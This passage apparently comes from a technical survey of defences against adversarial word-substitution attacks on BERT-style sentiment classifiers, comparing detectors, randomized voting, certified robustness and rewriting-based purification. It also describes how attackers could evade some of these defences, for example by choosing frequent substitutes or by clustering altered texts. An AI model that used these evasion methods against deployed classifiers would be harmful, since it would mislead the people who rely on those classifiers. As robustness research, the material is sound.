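2. For each suspect, a second BERT model hides the word and predicts, from the two words on either side, the vector of the word that belongs there.
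3. DISP puts in the word whose vector lies nearest to the prediction.
4. The classifier labels the repaired text.

The replacement does not have to be the original word. In one test sentence, DISP replaced the misspelling "orignal" with "imaginative", and the classifier labelled the sentence correctly. DISP's discriminator learns from reviews with five kinds of random change: inserting a letter, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a word with a random one, or replacing it with one of the ten words whose vectors are nearest.

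To test DISP, Zhou and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each review and kept one that changed BERT's label or, if none did, the one BERT labelled with the least confidence. This attack is milder than TextFooler. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Texts and changes | Altered words found | Flagged words that were really altered | BERT under attack | With DISP | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
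| SST-2, all five kinds | 77 | 83 | 63.5 | 80.8 | 60 |
| SST-2, nearby words | 55 | 48 | 65.6 | 77.8 | 46 |
| IMDB, all five kinds | 42 | 67 | 85.7 | 93.1 | 86 |
| IMDB, nearby words | 21 | 20 | 86.2 | 93.5 | 90 |

Clean accuracy stayed at 92.3% on SST-2 and fell from 94.3% to 93.8% on IMDB.

In the last row, DISP found only a fifth of the swapped words yet recovered 90% of the lost accuracy. This is probably because DISP was tested on a fixed attack set, whose texts lay only just across the boundary between the labels, so almost any further edit could move them back.

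On SST-2, missed words reduced accuracy more than bad replacements did. When Zhou and colleagues replaced every flagged word with the true original, accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 84.3%. The remaining 8-point gap to clean accuracy came from words the discriminator had not flagged.

Bad replacements can still flip a label. In a misspelled sentence that praised a "painfully funny ode to bad behavior", DISP used "silly" in place of "funny" and "one" in place of "bad", and BERT labelled the result negative.

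### Frequency-guided substitution

Attackers tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this on IMDB. The words that the genetic attack replaced typically occurred about 670 times in the training reviews, and their substitutes about 40 times. A classifier has probably seen the substitutes too rarely to learn their sentiment well.

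Their method, FGWS, reverses the process:

1. Pick out every word that is rarer in the training data than a set threshold.
2. List its nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors and its synonyms in WordNet.
3. Replace it with the most frequent of these, provided that this one is more common than the word itself.
4. Classify the old text $x$ and the new text $x'$, and flag $x$ if the score of its predicted label $y$ drops by more than a limit $\gamma$:

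$$F_y(x) - F_y(x') > \gamma.$$

Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of the clean reviews in a validation set.

In one example, PWWS replaced "smart" and "sweet" with "impertinent" and "odoriferous" in the phrase "smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa labelled the sentence negative. FGWS restored both original words, and RoBERTa was then 99.9% confident that the sentence was positive. DISP replaced "impertinent" with "little" but left "odoriferous" unchanged, and RoBERTa was 79.3% confident that the sentence was positive.

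The next table compares the two methods on RoBERTa, again in per cent. Both wrongly flagged about 9% of clean IMDB reviews and 11% to 12% of clean SST-2 sentences.

| Texts and attack | Attacks caught: DISP | Attacks caught: FGWS | Accuracy under attack | After DISP | After FGWS | Share recovered: DISP | Share recovered: FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic | 70.4 | 81.5 | 47.7 | 74.1 | 80.6 | 58 | 72 |
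| IMDB, PWWS | 66.2 | 76.4 | 41.0 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 53 | 66 |
| SST-2, genetic | 57.2 | 57.0 | 40.8 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 36 | 39 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 59.6 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 36 | 55 |

The accuracies after repair apparently cover the repaired version of every altered review, whether or not FGWS flagged it. A developer could therefore run FGWS on all incoming text and ignore its flags. Doing this to clean text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 points on SST-2.

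These results also come from fixed attack sets, where even retraining with a new random seed recovers much of the lost accuracy. Still, FGWS helps more than random word replacement. For a CNN on IMDB under the genetic attack, replacing unknown words with random related ones raised accuracy from 10.7% to only 21.3%, while FGWS raised it to 68.5%.

Some false alarms involve crude substitutions. One fan wrote that he would "wholeheartedly recommend" a concert DVD. FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree" and made several other swaps, and RoBERTa's label changed to negative.

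### When the words contradict the label

TextFirewall, from 2021, uses a clue specific to sentiment. According to Alsmadi and colleagues, it calculates an impact value from the words' positive and negative effects on sentiment, and looks for a mismatch between this value and the model's label. Its developers tested it on IMDB and Yelp reviews altered by DeepWordBug, the genetic attack and PWWS, so the tests covered both misspellings and word swaps.

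When "horrific" replaced "terrible" in the review, the LSTM's label changed to positive. If TextFirewall counts "horrific" as strongly negative, it can flag the review because the positive label does not match the words. Unlike most flags, this one also suggests the correct label, which is negative.

The method relies on the impact values being more reliable than the classifier. If they come from the attacked model, its error on "horrific" will distort them too. Irony and negation are also likely to cause false alarms, because a scathing review can be full of words like "masterpiece" and "brilliant".

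### One corrector behind three detectors

In TextShield, detection and correction are only loosely linked. The detector measures each word's influence on the predicted label in four ways, and an LSTM learns which patterns in these measurements are typical of attacks. If a text is flagged, the corrector replaces its most influential words with their most frequent WordNet synonyms.

Shen and colleagues also attached this corrector to FGWS and to WDR, a detector that deletes each word in turn and records how the scores change. The table shows their results, in per cent, for BERT on IMDB.

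| Detector | TextFooler texts caught | Accuracy under TextFooler | PWWS texts caught | Accuracy under PWWS | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.0 | – | 40.7 | 92.3 |
| FGWS | 77.6 | 79.0 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 88.7 |
| WDR | 96.0 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 88.5 |
| TextShield | 98.0 | 86.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 88.3 |

WDR's detection rate on TextFooler's texts was 18 percentage points higher than FGWS's, but accuracy after correction was only 2.5 points higher with WDR. The comparison is rough because the detection rates come from the original papers, which used different texts.

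On these figures, TextShield recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy under both attacks but lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 4 points. This estimate is probably too favourable. The undefended accuracies on clean text and under PWWS are identical to those published with the Synonym Encoding Method. If Shen and colleagues copied them, the accuracies before and after repair were measured on different texts.

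### Filters that only remove texts

The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) measures how isolated a data point is compared with its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{B \in N_k(A)} \frac{\rho(B)}{\rho(A)}.$$

Here $N_k(A)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $A$, and $\rho$ is the density of points around a given point. An ordinary point scores about 1, and a point in a sparse area scores higher.

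In 2023, Omar and Sukthankar applied this to texts in *Text-Defend*. They used 20 neighbours, treated the outliers as adversarial examples and removed them from the data. The method does not replace words or assign new labels.

The reported detection rates are also unreliable. For BERT on MR, the filter is said to catch 75.2% of the genetic attack's texts with an F1 score of 89.1%. The F1 score combines the share $r$ of attacks caught with the share $p$ of flagged texts that really were attacks:

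$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

With recall $r$ at 75.2%, the F1 score cannot exceed 85.8% even if every flag is correct. Several results for DISP and FGWS are also identical for restaurant reviews and news stories, which is very unlikely if the tests were separate.

A follow-up, *TextGuard* (Omar and Albtosh, 2025), does report accuracies. With LOF, BERT's accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 13.0% to 88.4% on MR and from 10.0% to 92.6% on Yelp. The higher figures may overstate the recovery. Omar and Albtosh describe the method as "detecting and rejecting" adversarial examples, so these figures probably cover only the texts that passed the filter, as in the example of the 15 remaining reviews.

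### A model trained to spot replaced words

ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, learned its knowledge of English from a task very close to this one. A smaller model replaced some of the words in ordinary text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA had to tell which words were replacements. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, a paper from March 2026, use ELECTRA as a detector without any further training:

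1. ELECTRA gives each word piece a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious pieces.
3. The classifier processes the original and the masked text.
4. RTD-Guard flags the text if the score of the original label changes by more than 0.3.

The method is based on the assumption that an altered review's score depends heavily on the attacker's words, while a clean review's score hardly depends on its five oddest words. Masking the most influential words instead works less well, according to Zhu and colleagues, because those words often carry the opinion in a clean review. Masking them shifts the score and causes a false alarm.

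The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples against BERT that each method caught when it flagged 10% of clean texts. The last attack is a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on similarity and grammar.

| Attack | IMDB: FGWS | IMDB: RTD-Guard | Yelp: FGWS | Yelp: RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.6 | 98.5 | 84.7 | 99.1 |
| PWWS | 88.2 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 97.6 |
| BAE | 62.1 | 98.0 | 62.4 | 98.9 |
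| Strict TextFooler | 72.6 | 96.3 | 79.7 | 100 |

FGWS is weakest against BAE, which uses a language model to choose words that are likely in the context, and such words need not be rare. ELECTRA was trained on replacements from the same kind of model, which may explain why it detects BAE's replacements so well. Flagging BAE's altered texts may be more useful than correcting them, since people who read them often disagree with the original label.

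RTD-Guard outputs only a flag. In some of the published news examples, masking also restored the original label, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often this happens. They also didn't test the method on short reviews. In a 20-word sentence from MR, five masks could remove a quarter of the text, including the only word that expresses an opinion.

### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

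Studies of detectors usually test them on equal numbers of clean and altered texts. Altered texts are presumably much rarer among real reviews. Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of 10,000 reviews, and a detector catches 90% of the altered reviews and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Attacked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
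| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged reviews, or about 15%, were attacked. In general,

$$P(\text{attacked} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%.$$

If half the reviews were attacked, 95% of the reviews the detector flagged would be attacked ones, and its F1 score would be 92%. With about 1% attacked, its F1 score would be 26%. Against TextFooler on IMDB, RTD-Guard caught 98.5% of attacked reviews and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. At the same 1% attack rate, only about 9% of the reviews it flagged would be attacked ones.

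An operator who rejects every flagged review would block 495 unaltered reviews along with 90 altered ones. Flipping the labels would be worse, because it would correct at most 90 labels and make most of the other 495 wrong.

Replacing words does less harm, because a false alarm matters only if the repair changes a correct label. But small losses on clean text can still outweigh the gains when attacks are rare. On SST-2, FGWS raised accuracy under PWWS by 20.8 points and lowered accuracy on clean text by 1.8 points. If an attacker altered 1% of 10,000 sentences, running FGWS on all 10,000 would correct about 21 labels and make about 178 correct labels wrong. It would correct more labels than it made wrong only if the attacker had altered at least 8% of the sentences. On IMDB, where the loss on clean reviews was 0.2 points, the break-even point would be below 1%.

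### An attacker who uses only common words

FGWS replaces only words below a frequency threshold, so an attacker can evade it by choosing only substitutes above that threshold.

In one test, the genetic attack evaded FGWS by accident. It replaced "old" with "ancient" in a negative IMDB review, which changed RoBERTa's label to positive. FGWS left the review unchanged because "ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training reviews, too often for FGWS to replace it.

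In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes that were as frequent as the original words. This restriction weakened the attacks considerably because it left fewer candidates, but they left a full test to later work. An attacker doesn't need to match frequencies that closely, however. For example, "ancient" is almost 20 times rarer than "old", and FGWS still failed to detect it.

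DISP and RTD-Guard check whether a word fits its context, so an attacker cannot evade them just by choosing common words. However, anyone can download ELECTRA, so an attacker could run it on every candidate text and discard those that look suspicious. Omar and Sukthankar note that attackers could also evade the LOF filter by submitting clusters of similar altered texts, so that none of them is an outlier.

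Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested how much such screening hinders attackers by training a general anomaly detector and letting existing attacks use only texts that it rated as normal. The attacks' success rate fell sharply, whether they changed characters, words or whole sentences. A detector can therefore protect a classifier by limiting which texts an attacker can use, even if it never flags any.

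The remaining attacks are not flagged, so a defence that corrects only flagged texts leaves them misclassified. DISP, FGWS and RTD-Guard were all tested on texts altered to fool only the classifier, so the detection rates above do not show how many attacks would get through if they were also designed to evade the detector.

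## Random changes to the text followed by a vote

A defender who can't tell which words an attacker has altered can change words at random and check whether the label survives. The classifier labels many copies of the review, each with its own random changes, and a vote combines the results. If $f$ is the classifier and $Z$ is a random copy of the text $x$, the defended system's label is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(Z) = c\big),$$

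which is the label that the classifier gives to the largest share of copies. In practice, the defender estimates these shares from a limited number of copies.

Some versions average the classifier's scores instead of counting labels, which can give a different result. If three copies score 55%, 55% and 5% for "negative", the majority label is "negative", but the average score is 38%, so averaging gives "positive".

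A vote only helps if the classifier labels most of the copies correctly. If each copy has a 70% chance of a correct label, a vote over 25 copies is right about 98% of the time, but if the chance is 30%, the vote is right only about 2% of the time. The defence therefore assumes that random changes usually restore the correct label of an altered review and rarely spoil the label of a clean one. This is plausible for texts that only just fool the undefended classifier. However, an attacker who can query the voting system can keep searching for a text that the classifier mislabels in most of its copies.

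### Voting over sentences

Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, start from the idea that people can grasp a review's sentiment from a few key sentences. Their first version works as follows:

1. Split the review into sentences and make seven copies of each.
2. Pick a random word in a copy and either correct its spelling, replace it with a random WordNet synonym or delete it. Do this five times per copy.
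3. Classify every copy on its own.
4. Give the review the label with the most votes.

The second version draws a sentence at random, makes one such change and repeats this until it has 41 altered sentences to vote on. It ran nearly four times as fast as the first.

The researchers altered 100 IMDB reviews with each of six attacks and 77 with a seventh, by Kuleshov and colleagues, which replaces 10% to 30% of the words with synonyms. They ran each defence five times per attack and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy in per cent, which was 80% before any attack.

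| Attack | No defence | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 33 | 80.8 | 78.4 |
| DeepWordBug | 34 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Faster genetic attack | 44 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
| Kuleshov | 0 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| PWWS | 0 | 81.8 | 79.2 |
| TextBugger | 6 | 79.2 | 77.0 |
| TextFooler | 1 | 83.2 | 80.2 |

On these figures, the first version recovered 75% of the accuracy lost to Kuleshov's attack and between 93% and 106% of that lost to the other attacks. That would make it one of the best defences for sentiment models, and it needs no training.

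### Other explanations for the recovery

A change of model, rather than the random changes to the text, may explain much of the recovered accuracy. Swenor and Kalita altered the reviews to fool a BERT model trained on IMDB, but classified the randomly changed copies with a ready-made sentiment pipeline from Hugging Face. The pipeline was probably running a different model, because its 80% accuracy on clean reviews is well below the 92% or so that BERT usually reaches on IMDB. The accuracies without a defence seem to be those of the BERT model that the attacks targeted, and Swenor and Kalita don't report how accurately the pipeline labels the altered reviews without the random changes. Even retraining BERT with a new random seed recovers most of the accuracy lost on a fixed set of altered IMDB reviews.

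Comparing the two versions also suggests that the random changes do not undo the attacks. In a 20-word sentence, the second version's single change leaves any given altered word in place 95% of the time, compared with 77% for the first version's five changes. If the random changes undid the attacks, the first version should be clearly better, yet the second did slightly better against three of the seven attacks. Classifying sentences separately may also help by itself, because a sentence full of altered words then gets no more votes than any other.

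Swenor and Kalita didn't run the attacks again on the defended system, so an attacker who searches for changes that fool the vote might do much better. They also chose their settings using reviews altered by BAE, one of the seven attacks in the table. In those trials, with five changes per copy, accuracy was 79% with seven copies per sentence and 50% with ten. This drop is odd, because the extra copies come from the same random process and should make the vote steadier. For the second version, accuracy was 82% with 40 copies and 77% with 41.

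The researchers report significantly higher accuracy under three of the attacks than before them. But their reported spread of about one to five points covers only repeated runs on the same reviews. With 100 reviews, sampling error alone is about eight points either way.

They also offer two propositions to explain why the defence should work. The first compares the share of words that the attacker changed with the "probability" that the defence picks a given word, which they write as

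$$P = \frac{N\, l\, m!}{k!\,(m-k)!}$$

for $N$ sentences of $m$ words, with $l$ copies per sentence and $k$ changes per copy. For ten sentences of 20 words and the settings above, this comes to $10 \times 7 \times 15{,}504 = 1{,}085{,}280$. A probability can't exceed 1. The formula counts the ways of choosing five words from a sentence, multiplied by the number of copies, so it doesn't show that the defence overcomes the attack.

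The second proposition requires only more copies than altered words. Both propositions assume that picking an altered word undoes the attacker's change. But a spell checker leaves "horrific" alone, a random synonym of it may mislead the classifier just as badly, and deletion removes the word without restoring "terrible". If the three operations are equally likely, the first version deletes a given altered word from a 20-word sentence in only about 8% of copies.

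### Random synonyms

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, also train the classifier on random changes. Their method, RSE, replaces a random share of the words in each training text with random synonyms. It makes new replacements in every epoch, so the model trains on different variants of the same review without enlarging the training set. At test time, RSE classifies a single randomly changed copy of the text, without a vote.

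They ran the attacks directly against the defended models. The table gives the IMDB results under PWWS in per cent.

| Model | No attack, undefended | No attack, RSE | PWWS, undefended | PWWS, retrained on adversarial examples | PWWS, RSE | Share recovered by RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.8 | 87.0 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 82.2 | 89 |
| BiLSTM | 89.5 | 86.5 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 79.3 | 84 |
| CNN | 87.6 | 87.8 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 81.2 | 91 |

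By contrast, in Zhou and colleagues' tests of DNE, random synonyms gave little protection against the genetic attack. The attacks and synonym lists differ, but a gap this large suggests that RSE's protection depends heavily on how the attacker searches.

Random variation in the model's output makes the attacker's search harder. PWWS measures how much each word affects the score, but with RSE, part of each measured difference comes from the random synonyms in that copy. An attacker could filter out this noise by submitting each version several times and averaging the scores. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports a related result for a model that hides random words. The model tended to resist attacks best when it classified a single copy, and it became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew. If the protection came from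 the vote, more copies should have helped. The paper concludes that the robustness came largely from disrupting the attack's search.

*Randomized Substitution and Vote for Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) swaps random synonyms into 25 copies of the submitted text and adds up the classifier's scores for all of them. If the combined label differs from the label of the submitted text, the method flags the text as an attack. Unlike most detectors, it also supplies a replacement label. It works with an existing classifier and needs no further training. However, its IMDB results for five attacks come from a fixed set of adversarial texts. The only test that attacked the defended system used a CNN that sorts news stories by topic, not a sentiment classifier.

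### How a voting margin becomes a guarantee

If the attacker's swaps can change only a limited share of the votes, a large enough lead guarantees that the winning label will not change. This gives a certificate without the layer-by-layer calculations of interval bounds. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies the idea to synonyms. The defender draws random replacements from each word's perturbation set and trains the classifier on texts altered in the same way.

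Suppose that "terrible" and "horrific" each have a perturbation set of 100 words, and that 95 words are in both sets. The defender replaces every word of the review at random. Each copy of the original can then be paired with a copy of the attacked review so that 95% of the pairs are identical. The classifier must give identical texts the same label, so this swap can change at most 5% of the votes. For several swaps, the overlaps multiply:

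$$q = 1 - \prod_{j} \frac{|P_{w_j} \cap P_{w'_j}|}{|P_{w_j}|},$$

where $P_w$ is the perturbation set of word $w$, the attacker replaces $w_j$ with $w'_j$, and $q$ is the largest share of votes that can change. With two labels, the review is safe if the share of correct votes $p$ satisfies

$$p - q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose 90% of the copies of the original review get the correct label "negative", and every swap has an overlap of 95%.

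| Swaps | Votes that can change | Votes still certain to be "negative" | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 85.0% | yes |
| 3 | 14.3% | 75.7% | yes |
| 9 | 37.0% | 53.0% | yes |
| 10 | 40.1% | 49.9% | no |

"Negative" starts with a lead of 80 points. Every vote that changes sides reduces the lead by two, so the lead has to be more than twice $q$.

The defender only has an estimate of the true shares. Ye and colleagues use 5,000 copies and accept a 1% risk of certifying a review wrongly. With two labels, this means that the lead in the sample must exceed $2q$ by at least

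$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100 + \ln 2}{2 \times 5{,}000}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}.$$

Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word in an IMDB review, although a certificate for 200 swaps would be impossible at an overlap of 95%. They can do this because a word's perturbation set contains every word linked to it by chains of synonyms, provided there are fewer than 100. All the words in such a group have the same set, so their overlap is 100% and a swap within the group changes no votes. Only swaps in larger groups reduce the lead. SAFER treats the smaller groups much as the Synonym Encoding Method does, except that it replaces a word with a random member of its group instead of a fixed code.

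With a CNN on IMDB, SAFER had a certified accuracy of 81.2%, compared with 79.7% for interval bounds in the same test. It also works with BERT, where certified accuracy was 87.4%. On Amazon reviews with five labels, certified accuracy with the CNN was only 24.9% for SAFER and 14.0% for interval bounds.

The limit on set size can be too low or too high. With at most 20 words per set, the CNN's clean accuracy was 88.5%, but its certified accuracy was only 65.6% because the sets overlapped too little. With a limit of 1,000 words, clean accuracy was 67.5% and certified accuracy 65.1%, both low because the random replacements had changed the text too much.

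Ye and colleagues argue that BERT's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least as high as its certified accuracy. This is true only if TextFooler takes substitutes only from their synonym lists, which require a similarity of 0.8 between word vectors, whereas the standard attack accepts 0.5. Bouri and Saoud list an accuracy of 9.5% for BERT with SAFER under TextFooler on IMDB, slightly below the 10.3% for undefended BERT.

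### Hiding words

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, avoid synonym lists by hiding words instead of swapping in synonyms. Their method, RanMASK, replaces a random share of the words in each copy of the text with the marker used for missing words in BERT's original training. The classifier is trained to label texts masked this way, and a vote among its labels for the copies decides the final label. The method doesn't assume that the attacker uses only certain replacements, and even allows misspellings, because a changed word has no effect on copies in which it is hidden.

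If the attacker alters $d$ of $h$ words and each copy leaves $k$ words visible, the share of copies that show at least one altered word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\bigg/\binom{h}{k}.$$

In the worst case, the attacker controls all of these votes. Suppose 80% of the words in a 20-word sentence are hidden in each copy, leaving four visible, and 90% of the copies get the correct label.

| Altered words | Copies showing at least one | Correct votes left in the worst case | Certified |
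|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | yes |
| 2 | 37% | 53% | yes |
| 3 | 51% | 39% | no |

Zeng and colleagues relax this limit, since some of the affected copies already had the wrong label and changing those can't reduce the number of correct votes. They subtract $\beta\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the share of affected copies that originally had the correct label. The argument is sound, but they approximate $\beta$ by the overall share of correct votes, which amounts to assuming that the attacker picks words at random.

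Suppose, for example, that "terrible" is visible in 20% of the copies. All of these copies get the correct label, as do 60% of the others, so 68% of the votes are correct. The approximation gives $68\% - 68\% \times 20\% = 54.4\%$, which is enough for a certificate. But an attacker who replaces "terrible" may change every vote in the 20%, which would leave only $80\% \times 60\% = 48\%$ of the votes correct and flip the label despite the certificate.

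The published certificates also seem to be one word too large. With 30% of the words hidden, one altered word is visible in 70% of the copies, so no lead in the vote is large enough for a certificate. Yet Zeng and colleagues list one-word certificates at both 30% and 20%. Their procedure tests zero, one, two and more altered words until the condition for a certificate fails, then returns the number at which it failed. They report that over half of SST-2 sentences are robust to changes in any two words, but the correct number is probably one. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows a similar procedure on news stories, lists a one-word certificate with only 10% of the words hidden.

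Sentiment is also difficult for this defence because a short review may contain only one word expressing an opinion. With 90% of the words hidden, the classifier still identified the topic of 91.1% of news stories but was right on only 49.6% of SST-2 examples, no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues therefore hid 30% of the words when they attacked the SST-2 model, too few to provide any certificate. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent, with a vote over 100 copies.

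| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 17.0 |
| Words hidden at random | 93 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 27.5 |
| Unlikely words hidden more often | 91 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 41.7 |

Random hiding recovered 6% to 14% of the lost accuracy. The version in the last row recovered 19% to 32% by using a language model to find words that look out of place and hiding them more often, so it works partly as a detector. The certificate formula assumes that every word is equally likely to be hidden, so it doesn't apply to this version.

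Bouri and Saoud list 22.0% accuracy on IMDB for BERT with RanMASK under TextFooler, a recovered share of 14%. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) finds that RanMASK loses more clean accuracy on news stories than other defences and needs careful tuning of the share of hidden words. *RobustMask* (December 2025) also uses random hiding, but to protect models that rank texts.

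### Reordering, inserting and deleting words

The certificates so far assume that the attacked text has the same number of words in the same order. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend random sampling to other changes by choosing a suitable kind of randomness for each:

- For synonym swaps, the defender replaces words at random but favours close synonyms.
- For reordering, it shuffles words within groups.
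- For deletion, it blanks out random word vectors and shuffles the text.
- For insertion, it adds random noise to the word vectors and shuffles the text.

Each certificate has a radius, which limits the total change it covers. For synonym swaps, the radius adds up how far down the list of synonyms the attacker goes. The closest synonym counts as 1 and the fourth-closest as 4. If the leading label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, the radius is

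$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\big(1-p_A+p_B\big)\right\},$$

where a smaller $\epsilon$ means more randomness. With 90% of the votes for one label, 10% for the other and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the most random setting in the paper, the radius is about 80. That covers 80 swaps for the closest synonym or 20 swaps for the fourth-closest. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a swap of every word in an average IMDB review.

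With the least random settings, BERT's certified accuracy on IMDB was 89.6% for synonym swaps, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. These figures seem to count every correctly labelled review with a radius above zero, since separate graphs show the share falling as the radius grows. They are therefore not comparable with Ye and colleagues' certified accuracy for changes to every word.

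The insertion certificates are especially narrow. At a radius of 2, they protect BERT against only about 11% of random insertions chosen from the 50 words closest in meaning.

Zhang and colleagues also tested BERT on a fixed set of IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an undefended model. Text-CRS certified the correct label for 84.4% of them, and SAFER scored 83.8%. Bouri and Saoud also list 84.4% for Text-CRS, but only 9.5% for SAFER. They probably copied the Text-CRS figure from the fixed-set test, in which the two methods were almost level.

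### The cost in model runs

An ordinary classifier runs once per review, but with random sampling it runs once for every changed copy. Certificates need even more runs, because estimating the winning label's lead reliably takes far more copies than choosing the label.

| Method | Copies for a label | Copies for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Random Substitution Encoding | 1 | – |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | 25 | – |
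| Voting over sentences, first version | 7 per sentence | – |
| Voting over sentences, second version | 41 single sentences | – |
| SAFER | not stated separately | 5,000 |
| RanMASK | 1,000, or 100 in the attack tests | 5,000 |
| Text-CRS | 100 | 100,000 |

On hardware that classifies 1,000 reviews a second, a Text-CRS certificate would take 100 seconds per review. With its larger sample, Text-CRS limits the risk of a wrong certificate to 0.1%, compared with 1% for SAFER and 5% for RanMASK.

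Attacks on such a system also require a lot of computation from the defender. TextFooler averages 733 queries on an IMDB review, so at 100 copies per query the defender would have to run its model 73,300 times. Limiting queries per user would reduce this computation and also hinder the attacker.

Using fewer copies saves computation but makes the label less predictable. If 55% of a review's copies get the correct label, a vote over 101 copies gives the wrong label about 16% of the time. An attacker who submits the same review five times has a 57% chance of getting the wrong label at least once. The defender can prevent this by deriving the random changes from the text and a secret key, so the same review always gets the same copies.

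## Rewriting the whole text with a language model

Purification is meant to put the right word back where one has been altered, whereas a vote over random copies can only outweigh the altered word. A second model, the rewriter, turns each incoming review into a cleaner text with the same meaning, and the classifier receives only the new text. If $R$ is the rewriter and $f$ the classifier, the system's label for a text $x$ is $f(R(x))$. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers add random noise to a suspicious picture and use a generative model to reconstruct a clean one.

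The rewrite has to remove whatever misled the classifier while keeping the reviewer's opinion. A light rewrite may leave the misleading words in place, but a heavy one may change the opinion. Word-by-word repair, as in DISP, limits this risk by changing only suspicious words, whereas a model that rewrites the whole text can change any word.

### Hiding words and filling them in again

Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, use BERT as the rewriter:

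1. Make ten copies of the review. In each, hide random words behind BERT's marker for a missing word, and insert extra markers at random places.
2. Let BERT fill every marker with a word that suits the context.
3. Classify the ten refilled copies and average the scores.

RanMASK, by contrast, leaves the words hidden. In the main tests of the refilling method, a single BERT model both refills the hidden words and classifies the text, after adversarial training on word vectors. The attacks ran against this whole system. The table gives accuracy on IMDB in per cent, and "candidates" are the substitutes the attacker may try for each word.

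| Attack | Candidates | No defence | Mask and refill | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.1 | 93.0 | – |
| TextFooler | 12 | 20.4 | 81.5 | 83 |
| TextFooler | 50 | 2.8 | 51.0 | 53 |
| BERT-Attack | 12 | 18.5 | 76.7 | 77 |
| BERT-Attack | 48 | 3.2 | 44.5 | 45 |

A smaller test on 100 reviews suggests that refilling repairs little. With an ordinary BERT filling the gaps for a separate classifier, accuracy under TextFooler was 72% with ten copies but only 20% with one, compared with 10% for an undefended BERT. If refilling restored the original words, one copy should have been nearly enough. In a printed example, TextFooler changed "oil can not last forever" to "oils can not last endless". Only one of the four refilled versions has "forever" again, but the classifier labelled all four correctly.

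Using more than ten copies did not improve the defence further. Li, Song and Qiu suspect that averaging over more copies gives steadier scores, which help the attacker see small differences between substitutes. Some of the protection therefore probably comes from disrupting the attacker's search, as with random synonyms.

### A rewriter trained to undo attacks

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, train a rewriter on examples of the damage it should repair. Their ATINTER is a version of T5, a language model that turns one text into another. They ran TextFooler on the training sentences and kept every intermediate version, because each swap already lowers the score of the true label. If the attack turns $x$ into $\hat{x}_1$, then $\hat{x}_2$, and so on up to $\hat{x}_k$, the rewriter $T$ learns

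$$T(\hat{x}_i) = x \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k, \qquad T(x) = x.$$

The second rule trains the rewriting model to leave unaltered sentences alone. This works well, since BERT's accuracy on unaltered SST-2 sentences fell only from 92.4% to 92.0%.

The attacks ran through the rewriter, with no limit on queries. The table covers the SST-2 sentences that the model initially labelled correctly and shows the percentage that kept their label. The recovered shares are for all sentences, including those the model got wrong from the start.

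| Attack | No defence | ATINTER, 220 million parameters | ATINTER, 3 billion parameters | Share recovered, smaller | Share recovered, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.8 | 24.0 | 39.3 | 20 | 36 |
| TextBugger | 31.3 | 40.5 | 57.5 | 13 | 38 |
| PWWS | 13.4 | 22.9 | 35.1 | 11 | 25 |
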